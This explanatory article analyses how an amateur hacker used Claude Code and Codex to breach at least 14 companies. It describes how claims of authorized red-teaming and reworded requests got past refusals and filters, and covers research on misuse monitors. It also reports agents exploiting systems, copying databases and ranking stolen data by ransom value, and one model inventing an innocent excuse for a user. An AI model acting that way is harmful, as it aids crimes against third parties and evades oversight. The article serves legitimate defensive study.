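# Why the misuse safeguards on Claude and Codex did not stop an amateur hacker who breached 14 companies

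## The breaches and how they came to light

In the first half of 2026, a hacker with little apparent skill broke into at least 14 companies, using two commercial AI products to do most of the technical work. He mainly used Claude Code, made by the American AI company Anthropic, and occasionally Codex, made by its rival OpenAI. Both companies prohibit such use and build safeguards to prevent it. Outsiders know the case in unusual detail because he left his files on someone else's server. The server's owner gave them to OALABS, a group of security researchers also known as OpenAnalysis. OALABS published its account, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, on June 16, 2026.

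Claude Code and Codex are AI coding agents, which are language models connected to a computer where they can run commands, write and execute programs, read the results and choose the next step. Programmers use them to build and repair software, and can start one with a sentence of plain English. A session is one continuous run of an agent, including everything the person typed, every tool the agent called and every result. The model runs in the company's data centres, but the agent program keeps a transcript of each session on the machine it runs on. Binalyze's *AI Sessions*, a manual page for forensic software, lists what an investigator can get from such files, including when an agent ran, which project it was working on, and how many prompts and tool calls there were. The logs in this case also included the reasoning that the model wrote out before it acted.

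The hacker repeatedly told the agents that he was carrying out an authorized red team exercise, a claim central to the case. In such an exercise, an organization agrees to have its systems attacked to test its defences. Professional red teamers scan networks, break in and obtain sensitive data, much as criminals do. Security people call these skills and tools dual use because they serve both defenders and attackers.

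Anthropic and OpenAI have several layers of safeguards against misuse. They train their models to refuse some requests. Separate automated classifiers check inputs and outputs, and can block them, flag them or send them to a different model. Account controls determine who gets access. The companies also monitor each user's overall activity for signs of abuse and may ban the user. Claude Code also has permission controls, which let the user decide what the agent may do on the machine, but these don't protect third parties when the user is the attacker. The logs of more than 1,000 sessions record ten stops for violations of the companies' policies.

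### From a developer's server to the researchers

In early June, according to OALABS, a friend of the group discovered that an intruder was using the friend's server as a staging host, a machine from which to attack others. The friend downloaded the intruder's whole working directory and then cleaned up the server. The directory held complete installations of both agents, which the intruder had been running there remotely, along with their session logs and a large amount of AI-written tools and stolen material. There were so many sessions that OALABS had Claude write a program, ASF Triage, to help sort them.

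The break-ins had begun by early February 2026, though the report's date has left a common impression that they happened in June. When OALABS put the sessions in chronological order, the oldest were from a software developer who had first owned the Claude installation. The developer ran it on a rented server at the hosting company Hetzner and used it for website design and other ordinary projects. The hacker got into that server on February 2 and copied all of it on February 16 to a machine he controlled at another hosting company, Vultr. OALABS can date these steps because he used Claude in the break-in and it logged what it did. A copy of the installation later ended up on the friend's server, with the developer's old sessions still inside.

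The attacker probably made a habit of this. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) mentions other stolen Claude installations in the same directory, packed into archive files. Taking over someone else's agent also gave the attacker that person's access to the model, which bypassed the AI companies' checks on their customers.

The habit also helped identify him, because he put entire installations, including their histories, on servers that other people could inspect, and he used the same agent for private business. He had Claude edit his résumé, which gave his full name, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, worried that someone had got into one of his machines, he confirmed his home IP address to the agent while it investigated. From this and other evidence, OALABS concluded that he was a young man living in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

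According to the OALABS report, Claude ran on Opus 4.5 and Codex ran on GPT-5.2-Codex. Uren (2026) read the report the same way in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, an issue of a security policy newsletter. The safeguards should be judged on these models because OALABS names them in its count of safeguard stops.

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were both less than three months old when the hacker took the developer's server in February, according to Uren, who dates their releases to late November 2025 and mid-December. OALABS describes the models as at least one generation behind the frontier, and several commentators have emphasized their age. Those descriptions were fair in June.

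### The course of an intrusion

A typical break-in started with the hacker giving Claude a target and an instruction of a few words. Help Net Security gives the example "recon this" ("recon" is short for reconnaissance). The prompts were full of typing errors, but Claude worked out what each one required and did it.

The first stage was scanning. The hacker gave Claude ranges of internet addresses, domain names, or queries for Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Claude then probed the machines to see which services they exposed to the internet.

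Claude then checked what it had found against public lists of known vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit the ones that matched, and ran that code against the target. The reported break-ins used these published flaws on systems whose owners had not fixed them. Security specialists call them n-day flaws, in contrast to zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about. Claude did quickly, and for many targets, what a competent human attacker could have done with the same public information.

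Once inside, Claude searched the system for passwords, access keys, customer databases, invoices and financial records. According to HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities*, which reposts a trade-press article on the OALABS findings, Claude copied entire production databases to a machine the hacker controlled, where he could study them.

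In the last stage, Claude drafted a file called "PENTEST-REPORT" for each successful target, describing how it had gained access and what data was there. Legitimate penetration testers end a job with a similar document, but these reports also estimated in dollars what the stolen data might bring in, which a client would have no reason to request. In one session Claude ranked the breached companies by projected value in a report titled "Goldmine". The hacker eventually got a list of ways to make money from the breaches: extortion, selling the data or the access, fraud through company email accounts, and theft of funds. Most of the ten stops came at this stage, after the break-ins had succeeded.

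Codex played a small part in the breaches. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes it as a research and triage assistant. The hacker asked it how criminals buy and sell access to company networks, had it review reports, and consulted it about suspicious processes on his own machines. It refused some of his more direct requests, including ones to scan live targets without authorization, navigate the dark web, and print an access key. These refusals are weak evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were better, because he gave Codex far less to do than he gave Claude, and little of it was hacking.

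The hacker chose the targets, handed over credentials he already had, moved stolen installations from server to server and decided what to go after once he was in. According to Help Net Security, OALABS said that he seemed to lack both method and technical skill, and that the agent made up for much of this. Uren's phrase "partially automated" fits the record better than some press accounts, which go well beyond OALABS's assessment. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* puts "hacker" in quotation marks on the ground that the agents did all the hacking without much input from him. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* credits the agents with "all the legwork".

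In August 2025 Anthropic described an earlier data-extortion campaign, against at least 17 organizations according to VPNCentral, in which the attacker had also used Claude Code at every stage. That attacker evidently had methods of his own, since he gave the agent a standing file of preferred tactics and techniques. Claude still made many of the decisions, such as how to get into a network and which data to take. In the 2026 case, by contrast, OALABS found little sign that the attacker had a method of his own. According to BGR, OALABS thinks he may even have had another AI agent write some of his prompts.

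This doesn't prove he would have failed without the agents. Ready-made tools for exploiting known flaws existed long before them, and many unskilled people have used such tools to do damage. The logs are good evidence of who did the work, but they contain only hints about what he could have done alone, mainly his vague requests and his carelessness about being caught.

### The bitcoin wallet

The most valuable thing he found was a wallet holding close to 70 bitcoin, which BGR values at $4 million. It was on a compromised machine that ran a node of the Lightning Network, a system for fast bitcoin payments. He copied the wallet's database, but it was encrypted and useless to him without the password.

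He then had Claude design a system to guess the password by brute force, trying one candidate after another. HEAL Security reports that the plan spread the work over 14 machines he had already compromised, including government servers. The similarity to the number of breached companies, which was at least 14, seems to be a coincidence, since the government servers cannot have belonged to companies. The attempt failed, and it was unlikely to succeed unless the password was weak. Fourteen similar machines work at most 14 times as fast as one, while each extra random character, drawn from the 95 or so on a keyboard, makes the search about 95 times as long.

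OALABS also found nothing in the logs to confirm that he made money from the rest, whether by selling data, extorting a victim or stealing funds. But a sale would go through a criminal forum or a private chat, so a coding agent's logs would have no record of it unless he mentioned it. He did copy the data and ask what it was worth.

### One directory, one research group

Everything known about this campaign comes from one copied directory, which the research group OALABS received from a friend and analysed. OALABS has not named the victims, so nobody else can check its count against the companies' own records. The press coverage doesn't independently confirm the findings, because it all goes back to the OALABS report. TechRadar, for example, took its story from Help Net Security, which took it from OALABS.

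The main findings nevertheless look solid. Session logs are recorded automatically during the work, the hacker had no reason to expect anyone else to read them, and they were stored with the tools and data they describe. Where the evidence for a breach is Claude's own reports, some caution is needed, because an agent can overstate its success. A copied customer database is stronger evidence. OALABS gives the figure of 14 as a minimum. The directory came from one server, and the hacker had other machines.

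It is unclear how many of the recovered sessions were attacks. OALABS refers in one place to more than 1,000 sessions in total for the two agents, and in another to more than 1,000 "attacker sessions". The recovered folders also contained the developer's website projects, and the hacker used some sessions for job applications. Any rate calculated by dividing the ten stops by the total number of sessions is therefore uncertain too, though stops would still be very rare if only half the sessions were attacks.

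The logs also record only what reached the hacker's machine. If a monitoring system at Anthropic or OpenAI raised an alert that led to no action, nothing on his disk would show it.

Several retellings have added errors. *When the guardrails held and the attack still worked*, a blog post from the security vendor Mend.io, says the server was turned into a honeypot, a decoy set up to watch intruders. In OALABS's account, the owner copied the files and cleaned the machine. *Mythos Buster*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, says OALABS published the full session logs, but OALABS published an analysis of them. The same post claims that rewording a blocked request worked every time, and Uren writes much the same. However, BGR reports one refusal that held, when the hacker went after the accounts of a private individual and their family. BGR places the résumé before the hacking spree, but Uren says he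 edited it on the compromised server, which would mean at least one break-in had already happened.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported in August on a study by Talos, the threat intelligence group of the network company Cisco. Talos examined material that other hackers had accidentally left exposed online, including prompt histories from the AI tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Like OALABS, it found that the hackers got past the models' guardrails easily. This makes OALABS' general account much easier to believe, though it does not confirm the 14 breaches.

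AI companies sometimes catch such campaigns themselves. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity and traced it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets and breached a small number of them. The amateur's campaign instead became public because the owner of a hacked server looked at what the intruder had left there and happened to know some malware analysts.

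## Why the models accepted the claim of authorized testing

The hacker told both agents that he had permission to attack the companies on his list. He didn't, but neither Claude nor Codex had any way to find that out. An honest penetration tester would have said much the same thing, and the developers wanted their models to be useful to such testers.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it will continue a request for malware as readily as a request for a recipe. It learns to refuse in later training. The developer writes rules about what the model should and shouldn't help with, gathers examples of both kinds of request, and adjusts the model until it tends to answer as the rules require. This training produces only a tendency, which carries over with varying success to requests nobody anticipated.

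OpenAI described its version of this in the September 2025 system card (a developer's report on its safety tests of a new model) for GPT-5-Codex, an earlier Codex model. The company trained the model to follow written safety specifications, which required it to refuse certain high-risk requests, give only background or defensive information in reply to others, and handle dual-use work "without excessive refusal or hedging". OpenAI's policy experts wrote test cases to check whether the training worked. GPT-5-Codex got a perfect score on refusing to write malware, and an older model, codex-1, got 0.98.

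The hacker used a later model, GPT-5.2-Codex. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained it to be as helpful as possible on cybersecurity topics while refusing or toning down operational guidance for abuse, such as malware creation, credential theft and chained exploitation (combining several flaws to get further into a system). OpenAI also wanted its safeguards to leave room for authorized research, and it conceded that "defensive and offensive behaviors often look very similar". Whether the model should help therefore depends largely on whether the work is authorized, which is a fact about the world outside the conversation.

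When a model decides how to answer, its only information about the situation comes from the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run. It can't call the target to confirm that a test is authorized. A coding agent with internet access can look some things up, such as who owns a domain or whether a company runs a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. But a private red team exercise usually leaves no public trace, so an agent would learn very little from finding no record of one. A signed letter of permission pasted in by the user wouldn't be independent evidence, because it would also come from the user.

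Models do sometimes contradict a user's assumptions. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the Claude model in this case, reports a test built on questions about invented scientific concepts. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of going along with a premise that it had recognized as false when asked directly. But a model can resist a false claim in this way only if it has learned something that conflicts with the claim. Opus 4.5 could not have learned from its training data whether a specific company had hired a specific stranger to attack it in 2026.

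Attackers had used this pretext before. In the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, the attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was taking part in defensive testing, according to Anthropic's account as quoted in Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*. Anthropic therefore knew of the pretext some two months before it released Opus 4.5, which makes the later failure look worse. The failure is less damning than it seems, though, because a model trained to distrust the claim will also distrust people who make it truthfully.

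### Ten blocks in more than 1,000 sessions

OALABS counted nine policy violations from Claude and one from Codex in more than 1,000 attacker sessions. That is about one per 100 sessions, which shouldn't be read as a 1% refusal rate, because a session can include many requests. Sessions also vary widely in size. Cisco Talos's August 2026 study of logs left exposed by other hackers describes one operator whose agent took more than 4,200 actions with its tools in just two sessions, and another whose 64 sessions contained a little over 500 shell commands, or about eight each. The refusal rate per request in the OALABS case can't be calculated without the number of requests, but it must have been lower than the rate per session if the hacker typically made more than one request per session.

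OALABS's description of the logs lists policy violations separately from the hacker's prompts, the tools used and the model's written-out reasoning, so "policy violation" seems to mean an event that the software records when the provider stops a request. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduces a stop of this kind from Claude Code. In place of the model's reply, the service returned an "API Error" with a link to Anthropic's usage policy. A filter separate from the model can produce such a message. When the model itself declines, the log records its refusal as an ordinary reply, and someone has to read the reply to know that it is a refusal.

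OALABS appears to have left at least two of these ordinary refusals out of its count for Codex. It counted one violation, but VPNCentral lists three refusals, over the live scan, the dark web and the access key.

However, some of the ten blocks may have been refusals in the model's own words. In a passage quoted by Help Net Security, OALABS wrote that the two models, when they blocked requests, were "often correctly identifying" that making money from stolen data was probably not part of a legitimate exercise. A stock error message wouldn't include that explanation, though it could have come from the reasoning logged around the blocks. Ten is probably the minimum number of times something stopped the hacker, with an unknown number of plain refusals left uncounted.

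A block also does not necessarily mean that a safeguard recognized an attacker. OALABS researchers triggered "multiple" violations themselves when they had Claude build a program to sort the recovered logs. The hacker triggered nine over months of breaking into companies. The comparison is rough, since OALABS gives no exact number and may have used a newer model with different filters.

### What the models objected to

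Most of the ten blocks came when the hacker asked how to profit from what he had stolen, so at most four applied to everything else, including the scanning, the exploits and the copying of databases.

The hacker's cover story explains this pattern fairly well. If he really had been a red teamer, he would have had good reason to scan a network, break into it and collect some data as proof, but no reason to ask what the data might fetch from criminals. Claude therefore needed only a general idea of what red teamers do to object to the sale of the data. To object to the break-in, it would have needed to know that the target had never agreed, and the models couldn't test whether the hacker's story was true.

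BGR reports only one refusal that held, and it follows the same logic. Claude refused a request involving the accounts of an individual and their family on the grounds that authorized red team exercises don't target specific people. The request would therefore have been improper even from a genuine red teamer.

Codex's refusals are harder to explain this way. VPNCentral describes the live scan as "without authorization", which suggests that the hacker may have left out his usual claim when he asked for it, or that Codex didn't accept the claim. OALABS, however, says he framed all his requests as authorized work. Printing an access key resembles credential theft, which OpenAI had specifically trained the model to refuse. The dark-web request could have been part of his research into how criminals sell access to company networks, in which case it belongs with the other requests about money.

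However, Claude was inconsistent about money. It included dollar estimates in its reports on the breached companies, though only in some of them according to VPNCentral, and it produced the "Goldmine" ranking of ransom values after the hacker called the question security research. On other occasions, Claude or a filter blocked this kind of content.

OALABS says that after a block the hacker reworded the request and put more emphasis on his claim of authorization. This worked for questions about money, which the claim wouldn't have justified even if it had been true. Clients want to know what a breach would cost them, and a penetration tester may well estimate it, so a request to price stolen data can pass as a request to assess the damage. An attack on a family's private accounts doesn't resemble any such legitimate task, which may be why that refusal held, though this is a guess based on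 one case.

Models are also designed to reconsider a refusal when the user explains the request. Any model that refuses dangerous requests will refuse some innocent ones, and legitimate users would find it very annoying if explaining their work never changed the answer. But a false explanation can be as detailed and polite as a true one, and the person giving it loses nothing by trying again.

Missing information explains only part of this. Talos found a case in which the evidence against the user was already in the conversation. The operator of a bulk-email system was using an AI model to send messages about a supposed account update to millions of people. The model pointed out that people on another company's customer list had never signed up for his service, and called the messages "phishing-adjacent". He replied that they were old users of his. The model then reversed itself, wrote that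 "the ethical question evaporates", and made up an innocent explanation for why the lists carried other companies' names. The operator hadn't suggested that explanation, and his earlier descriptions of the lists contradicted it.

Something similar probably happened with the ransom ranking. Claude could not have detected the hacker's lie when he asked it to scan a range of addresses. By the time it was sorting several companies' stolen data by what each might pay, it had strong evidence that he was lying, but it still accepted his claim that the work was authorized testing.

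### How the models did in misuse tests

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 for this kind of misuse before release. The model's system card gives results for malicious coding requests, for malicious and legitimate requests in Claude Code, and for harmful tasks where the model operates a computer's ordinary programs.

| Test of Opus 4.5 | Prompts | Score | Score with added instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
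| Malicious coding requests: share refused | 150 | 100% | not reported |
| Malicious requests in Claude Code: share refused | 49, each run 10 times | 77.80% | 97.35% |
| Dual-use and harmless requests in Claude Code: share helped with | 61, each run 10 times | 93.07% | 96.52% |
| Harmful computer-use tasks: share refused | 112 | 88.39% | not reported |

The perfect score in the top row means little. Anthropic called that test saturated, meaning it had become so easy that it no longer separated good models from better ones, and said it was working on harder cases.

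The Claude Code test is closer to what the hacker did. Its 49 malicious prompts included requests for malware, code to knock websites offline, and software to spy on people. Without extra guidance, Opus 4.5 complied in more than a fifth of the runs. Anthropic then added instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's first message. It also added a reminder, each time the model reads a file, to consider whether the file is malicious. With both measures, the model complied in about 13 of 490 runs, a refusal rate of 97.35%. Anthropic said it would use both in Claude Code with Opus 4.5, so this is the rate to compare with the logs.

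Claude refused 97% of malicious requests in Anthropic's test, but most of what the hacker asked for would have belonged in the other half of the test, where the model scores by helping. That half covers dual-use and harmless requests, such as running network reconnaissance tools, testing websites for vulnerabilities and analysing data from a penetration test. Those tasks are close to the early stages of his intrusions as he described them to Claude. Given the information Claude had, its help with the scanning was more or less what Anthropic had been measuring as good behaviour.

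The jump from 78% to 97% also shows that a small amount of added text changed the model's decision in nearly a fifth of the runs. That helps when Anthropic writes the text, but users write text too, and the hacker's claim of authorization was in effect an added instruction about how to interpret his requests.

Anthropic ran each prompt ten times, which measures how consistently the model responds to the same words, but the hacker changed his words when he met resistance. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic used adaptive attackers to test a different threat, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads on an innocent user's behalf. In the coding version of that test, with the model reasoning at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 10% of the time. Anthropic warned in the same part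 of the card that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", yet its misuse test for Claude Code was a fixed collection of prompts. An adaptive version, with a simulated user who lies about permission and tries again after each refusal, would have been much more informative about a case like this one.

OpenAI measured how often GPT-5.2-Codex complied with OpenAI's cyber policy on requests kept out of the training data. The model did better than GPT-5.1 Thinking and slightly worse than GPT-5.2 Thinking. It also did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on a test that combines forbidden requests with known tricks for getting around refusals. OpenAI considered this acceptable because it didn't expect anyone to use a coding model for conversation. The hacker did use it partly for conversation, including questions about criminal markets. But he did so little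 hacking with Codex that it's impossible to tell from the logs whether the lower score mattered.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, though it refuses more legitimate ones too. It also tends to raise concerns earlier, for instance by asking what something is for before starting work. That should help against people who haven't thought of an answer, but the hacker had one ready from the start.

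### Other hackers' logs

The Talos study suggests that his experience was fairly ordinary. Most of the time, the user claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model went ahead. Some users said they owned the equipment, and others said they were taking part in a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, in which people hack systems set up for the purpose. Talos found no elaborate technical tricks for getting past the models' safeguards, and says this was true across models and platforms.

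Some of these claims were weaker than the Claude hacker's. The operator with the two giant sessions kept describing the work as a capture-the-flag contest, although the targets included live surveillance-camera services. The agent found recordings that anyone could reach without an account, some almost a day long, and built a player for the streams. Contests normally take place on systems built for them, so the agent had reason to doubt the story from what it found.

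But the models in the Talos logs pushed back more than one might expect from OALABS's count. One user, who seemed to be a novice hoping to earn bug bounties, asked for a test of a company's systems. The model answered that testing without authorization would break American computer-crime law, and asked for a link to the bounty programme or a written statement of what the user was allowed to test. In another exchange, it agreed to confirm flaws by reading data but refused to change anything on a live system. At times, though, the user got it to continue just by repeating that this was a bug bounty.

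A Brazilian operator got similarly mixed treatment. The model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written permission. It also recognized that a fake human-resources form was meant to steal passwords and refused to build it. In other conversations, the model attacked logins after the operator simply said that the site or server was their own. One log showed about 1.9 million passwords tried, none of which worked. Some of this operator's work may have been legitimate consulting, so accepting the claim may not always have been a mistake. The model's inconsistency about requiring proof is still hard to defend.

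Talos also describes a refusal that came too late, as most of the blocks did in the OALABS case. A user said he wanted to test his home network's defences against floods of traffic. After some questions about the target, the model built the tool. It emerged only later that he seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, which he could use to flood other people's networks. The model then repeatedly refused to continue, but he already had the basic software. In another case the model refused in time, but the user switched to an uncensored model that did the work.

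The study has no refusal rate to compare with OALABS's figures. Its sample is also skewed because it includes only people who left their logs exposed, and someone who gave up after an early refusal would have left little worth studying. The study is good evidence that unverified claims of permission often work, but we can't reliably estimate their success rate from it.

Talos also found at least one case where the agent was apparently right to believe the user. A researcher had given it a file listing which of a company's systems a private bug bounty covered, which were off limits, and the reward for each type of flaw. The agent cooperated without objection and helped produce more than 40 findings, and Talos judged the work legitimate. For several of the other operators who said they were doing red team or bug bounty work, Talos found it difficult to tell, even from their logs, whether they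 had a client or had invented one to get the model's help.

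## Why malicious intent is hard to see in a coding session

A session log, like those behind Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, records commands, their output and whatever the user chose to type. Whether the commands amount to a crime depends on who owns the target, whether the owner gave permission and where the data goes, and a reader usually can't determine any of these from the log.

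### The same work with and without permission

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a guide cited in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), divides a penetration test into seven phases. In the first, pre-engagement, the tester and the client agree on the targets and the limits. The last is a report that recommends improvements, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025). The hacker skipped pre-engagement, but after that his intrusions followed much the same course as a test.

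| Step | Authorized test | The hacker's intrusions | Deciding fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | Client and tester settle targets and limits | He told the agent that he had permission | Whether a client exists and agreed |
| Scanning | Tester probes the client's machines | Claude probed addresses, domains and Shodan results | Who owns the machines |
| Breaking in | Tester runs exploits for known flaws | Claude did the same | Whether the owner agreed |
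| Searching | Tester collects passwords and enough data to prove access | Claude collected passwords and copied whole databases | Who controls the copy |
| Reporting | Client gets a report with recommended repairs | He got a report, with estimates of what the data might bring in | Who the report is for |

An authorized security test and a criminal attack could use identical commands in the scanning and break-in stages. Years earlier, OALABS had studied the leaked attack manual of the Conti ransomware gang and concluded that "who pays for the report" is often the only difference between a red team exercise and a ransomware incident.

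The log shows the address to which Claude copied a database. But testers also rent servers from ordinary hosting companies, so the address alone doesn't show whether a consultant or a thief controls the machine. Copying a whole database is more suspicious, because a sample is usually enough to prove access, but some red team exercises simulate bulk theft to test whether the client's defenders notice.

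Documents provided in the session don't help much in judging intent either. HEAL Security reports that the hacker often supported his story with engagement documents that an AI had written.

### One request, one session, many sessions

A safeguard can look for bad intent in a single request, in a whole session, or in everything a user has done over weeks or months.

The hacker's individual requests contained little detail. An administrator might ask an agent to "recon" a server for legitimate reasons, and the hacker often typed little more than that. He left the details to the agent, so a filter that searches the user's messages for signs of an attack would have found few. Cisco Talos found the same habit in the logs of the bulk-email operator, who often named a result and left the model to work out how to get it.

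A safeguard therefore has to judge what the agent does. This gives it much more to read, but the agent planned its work assuming the job was legitimate, so its notes and reports resemble a professional tester's. One file, for example, was named "PENTEST-REPORT".

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* that judging an agent's actions is also harder than judging a chatbot's answers. They gave agents harmful tasks on a test computer, such as disabling the firewall or adding a hidden user with full privileges, and had four language models act as monitors. The monitors were right 77% of the time on average. Letting them read the agent's written reasoning helped a little, and summarizing the activity in layers improved the results by up to 13%. Many of these tasks look suspicious in themselves, unlike a scan of a company's web server, so monitors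 may well be less accurate in a case like this one.

Intent is easier to judge from a whole session than from a single request. Once Claude had scanned a company, broken in, collected its passwords and copied its customer database, the user was clearly not an administrator doing maintenance, but he could still have been a penetration tester. Stronger evidence of crime came in the sessions where he asked what the data would sell for, and by then he already had it.

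An agent normally starts a new session with no record of earlier ones. While it was breaking into one company, Claude would not have known about the others unless the hacker mentioned them or it came across the files. The "Goldmine" ranking was an exception, because it brought several victims together in one session. Unlike the model, the AI company can in principle examine all the sessions from one account.

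### What the sessions show together

Even the most obvious sign of malicious intent across the sessions, the number of victims, is weaker evidence than it seems. The hacker breached at least 14 companies in a few months, but a consulting firm could test that many clients in the same time, and a busy bug bounty hunter could test more.

The way the hacker found his targets is a clearer sign of malicious intent. A penetration tester works from a list supplied by the client, which normally also includes what is off limits. The hacker found some of his targets through Shodan searches, which select machines by what they run, regardless of who owns them. Researchers also survey the internet this way, but they don't break into the machines they find. The published accounts contain no sign that he ever gave Claude a genuine scope, with exclusions and a named contact.

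VPNCentral advises companies to watch for repeated claims of authorized testing with no matching engagement records. This is good advice for a company checking its own staff and contractors, because it has those records, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't have them.

Dollar figures in a single report are weak evidence of malicious intent, since security testers also estimate what a breach would cost. A ranking of several companies by what their data might earn is much harder to explain as legitimate testing, because each client pays for a report on itself and a tester would normally have to keep the findings from other clients.

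The reports may also have lacked advice on repairs, which a client would expect. HEAL Security describes them as covering how Claude got in, what it found and how to profit from it, and none of the published descriptions mentions repairs. If the reports contained no such advice, a monitor could have detected that by reading a few of them.

The clearest sign was probably his use of other people's machines. He ran the agents on one hacked server and planned to use others to crack the bitcoin wallet. Testers sometimes use one compromised machine to reach another, but only within the systems the client has agreed to include, and no client can authorize the use of a third party's servers. A monitor could look for this simply by flagging any address that appears as a target in one session and as the user's own equipment in another, when the two sessions concern different organizations.

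Some of the evidence was also split between two companies. The hacker used Claude for most of the hacking but asked Codex how criminals sell access. Analysts who study criminal markets ask such questions too, so OpenAI had little reason to treat them as a confession. The questions would have looked much more suspicious alongside the records of the break-ins, which Anthropic held.

### Whether people can tell the difference

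In an editor's note to the OALABS report, one of its researchers doubts that even humans can distinguish legitimate red teaming from actual hacking. If they can't, it would be unreasonable to expect a language model to do so.

An incident from early 2026 gives this doubt some support. Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' computers for intrusions, was investigating a Linux machine on which criminals had installed cryptominers, programs that hijack a computer to earn cryptocurrency. The developer who used the machine was trying to remove them with Codex. According to Huntress' *Codex Red*, the agent's commands added noise that made the analysts' work harder. The summary in SecuriTricks' *Untangling a Linux Incident With an OpenAI Twist* (2026) adds that the commands resembled attackers' techniques and set off security alerts. Huntress eventually told the developer's actions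 apart from the intruders', but it had the machine's activity records and a customer who could answer questions.

OALABS apparently had no trouble deciding that the man in its logs was a criminal, but it knew from the start that he had hacked a server, because the logs came from the server's owner, a friend. Talos's analysts had no such prior knowledge about several of the operators they studied, and they couldn't decide whether those operators were criminals.

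So the doubt seems justified for people who have only a transcript, at least when the user never mentions selling anything. A proper test would give experienced analysts the logs of real red team exercises and real intrusions, without saying which were which, and count the mistakes. OALABS offers an opinion, not such a test. People's main advantage over a model is that they can make inquiries. An employee of the AI company can ask a user who the client is, find the client's number independently and call.

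### Research on harm spread over several tasks

Researchers have studied how a user can divide a harmful project into tasks that each look harmless, and Cisco Talos saw some hackers do this. OALABS doesn't describe the amateur as deliberately hiding his project this way, but his work was spread over hundreds of sessions, so the research is relevant to what a monitor could have noticed.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues compared judging single prompts with judging users. They wrote biology and cybersecurity questions that well-guarded models refuse, and had a model break each one into smaller questions. For the harmless set, they broke up questions that the same models almost always answer, taken from an existing test of hazardous knowledge. The two sets therefore cover similar subjects, as do the requests of testers and criminals.

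They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard, a ready-made filter from Meta, scored 0.60 on the broken-up prompts, and training it on examples raised this to 0.76. The researchers then had a larger model judge each user by up to 30 of that user's most suspicious prompts together, which raised the larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. But false positives increased considerably when most of a user's history was harmless. An account that included website projects and job applications would present the same difficulty.

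Showing a monitor more session history doesn't necessarily help it detect an attack. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested monitors on scenarios in which each session looks like plausible office or engineering work and only the combination is an attack, as in the espionage case Anthropic reported in November 2025. One monitor judged each session alone, and another read every prompt from every session in order. Both monitors' detection rates fell by about half on the scenarios written to be invisible within a single session. The detection rate of a third monitor, which kept only the 50 most informative fragments, fell much less. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each of its two sets, and all the monitors were Claude models.

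Azarafrooz could say what counted as an attack because every scenario came with a written policy stating what the agent was allowed and forbidden to do. A company that deploys an agent can write such a policy. For a stranger who says he is a red teamer, the equivalent would be his contract with the client, which the AI company hasn't seen.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) asked nine models for help with two projects, a phishing kit and a petrol bomb. The models gave substantial help in 18.7% of runs when they got the whole project in one prompt, and in 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. The paper's detector, also called Magnet, checks each session for items on an expert-written list, such as a form that captures passwords, and adds any it finds to a running inventory for that user. It raises an alarm when the inventory covers enough of what a known attack requires, regardless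 of what the user says about their purpose.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 individual transcripts, including 582 in which an agent completes a harmful project piece by piece. They set each monitor's sensitivity so that it flagged no more than 10% of the harmless transcripts.

| Study | What the monitor judged | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
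| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isak and Dressman | Each session alone | 44.6% | about 2% |
| Isak and Dressman | The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | about 4% |
| Isak and Dressman | Running inventory from all sessions | 75.0% | about 4% |
| Pramod and colleagues | The agent's current message | 78.4% | at most 10% |
| Pramod and colleagues | The whole transcript so far | 95.6% | at most 10% |

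The false-alarm rates for Isak and Dressman are estimates, because they report precision (the share of alarms that were correct) instead. Their numbers fit a test set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases. If that was the test set, the detector that judged sessions alone raised three false alarms, and the one that kept a running inventory raised six. The two studies used different material, so their rates can't be compared, but within each study the monitors given more information caught more attacks.

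An inventory like Magnet's would have made the hacker's story about authorization irrelevant, but a professional tester collects the same things he did, including working exploits, passwords and access to databases. The study's false-alarm rate of 4% is weak evidence of how often the method would flag professional testers, because the harmless cases were ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts.

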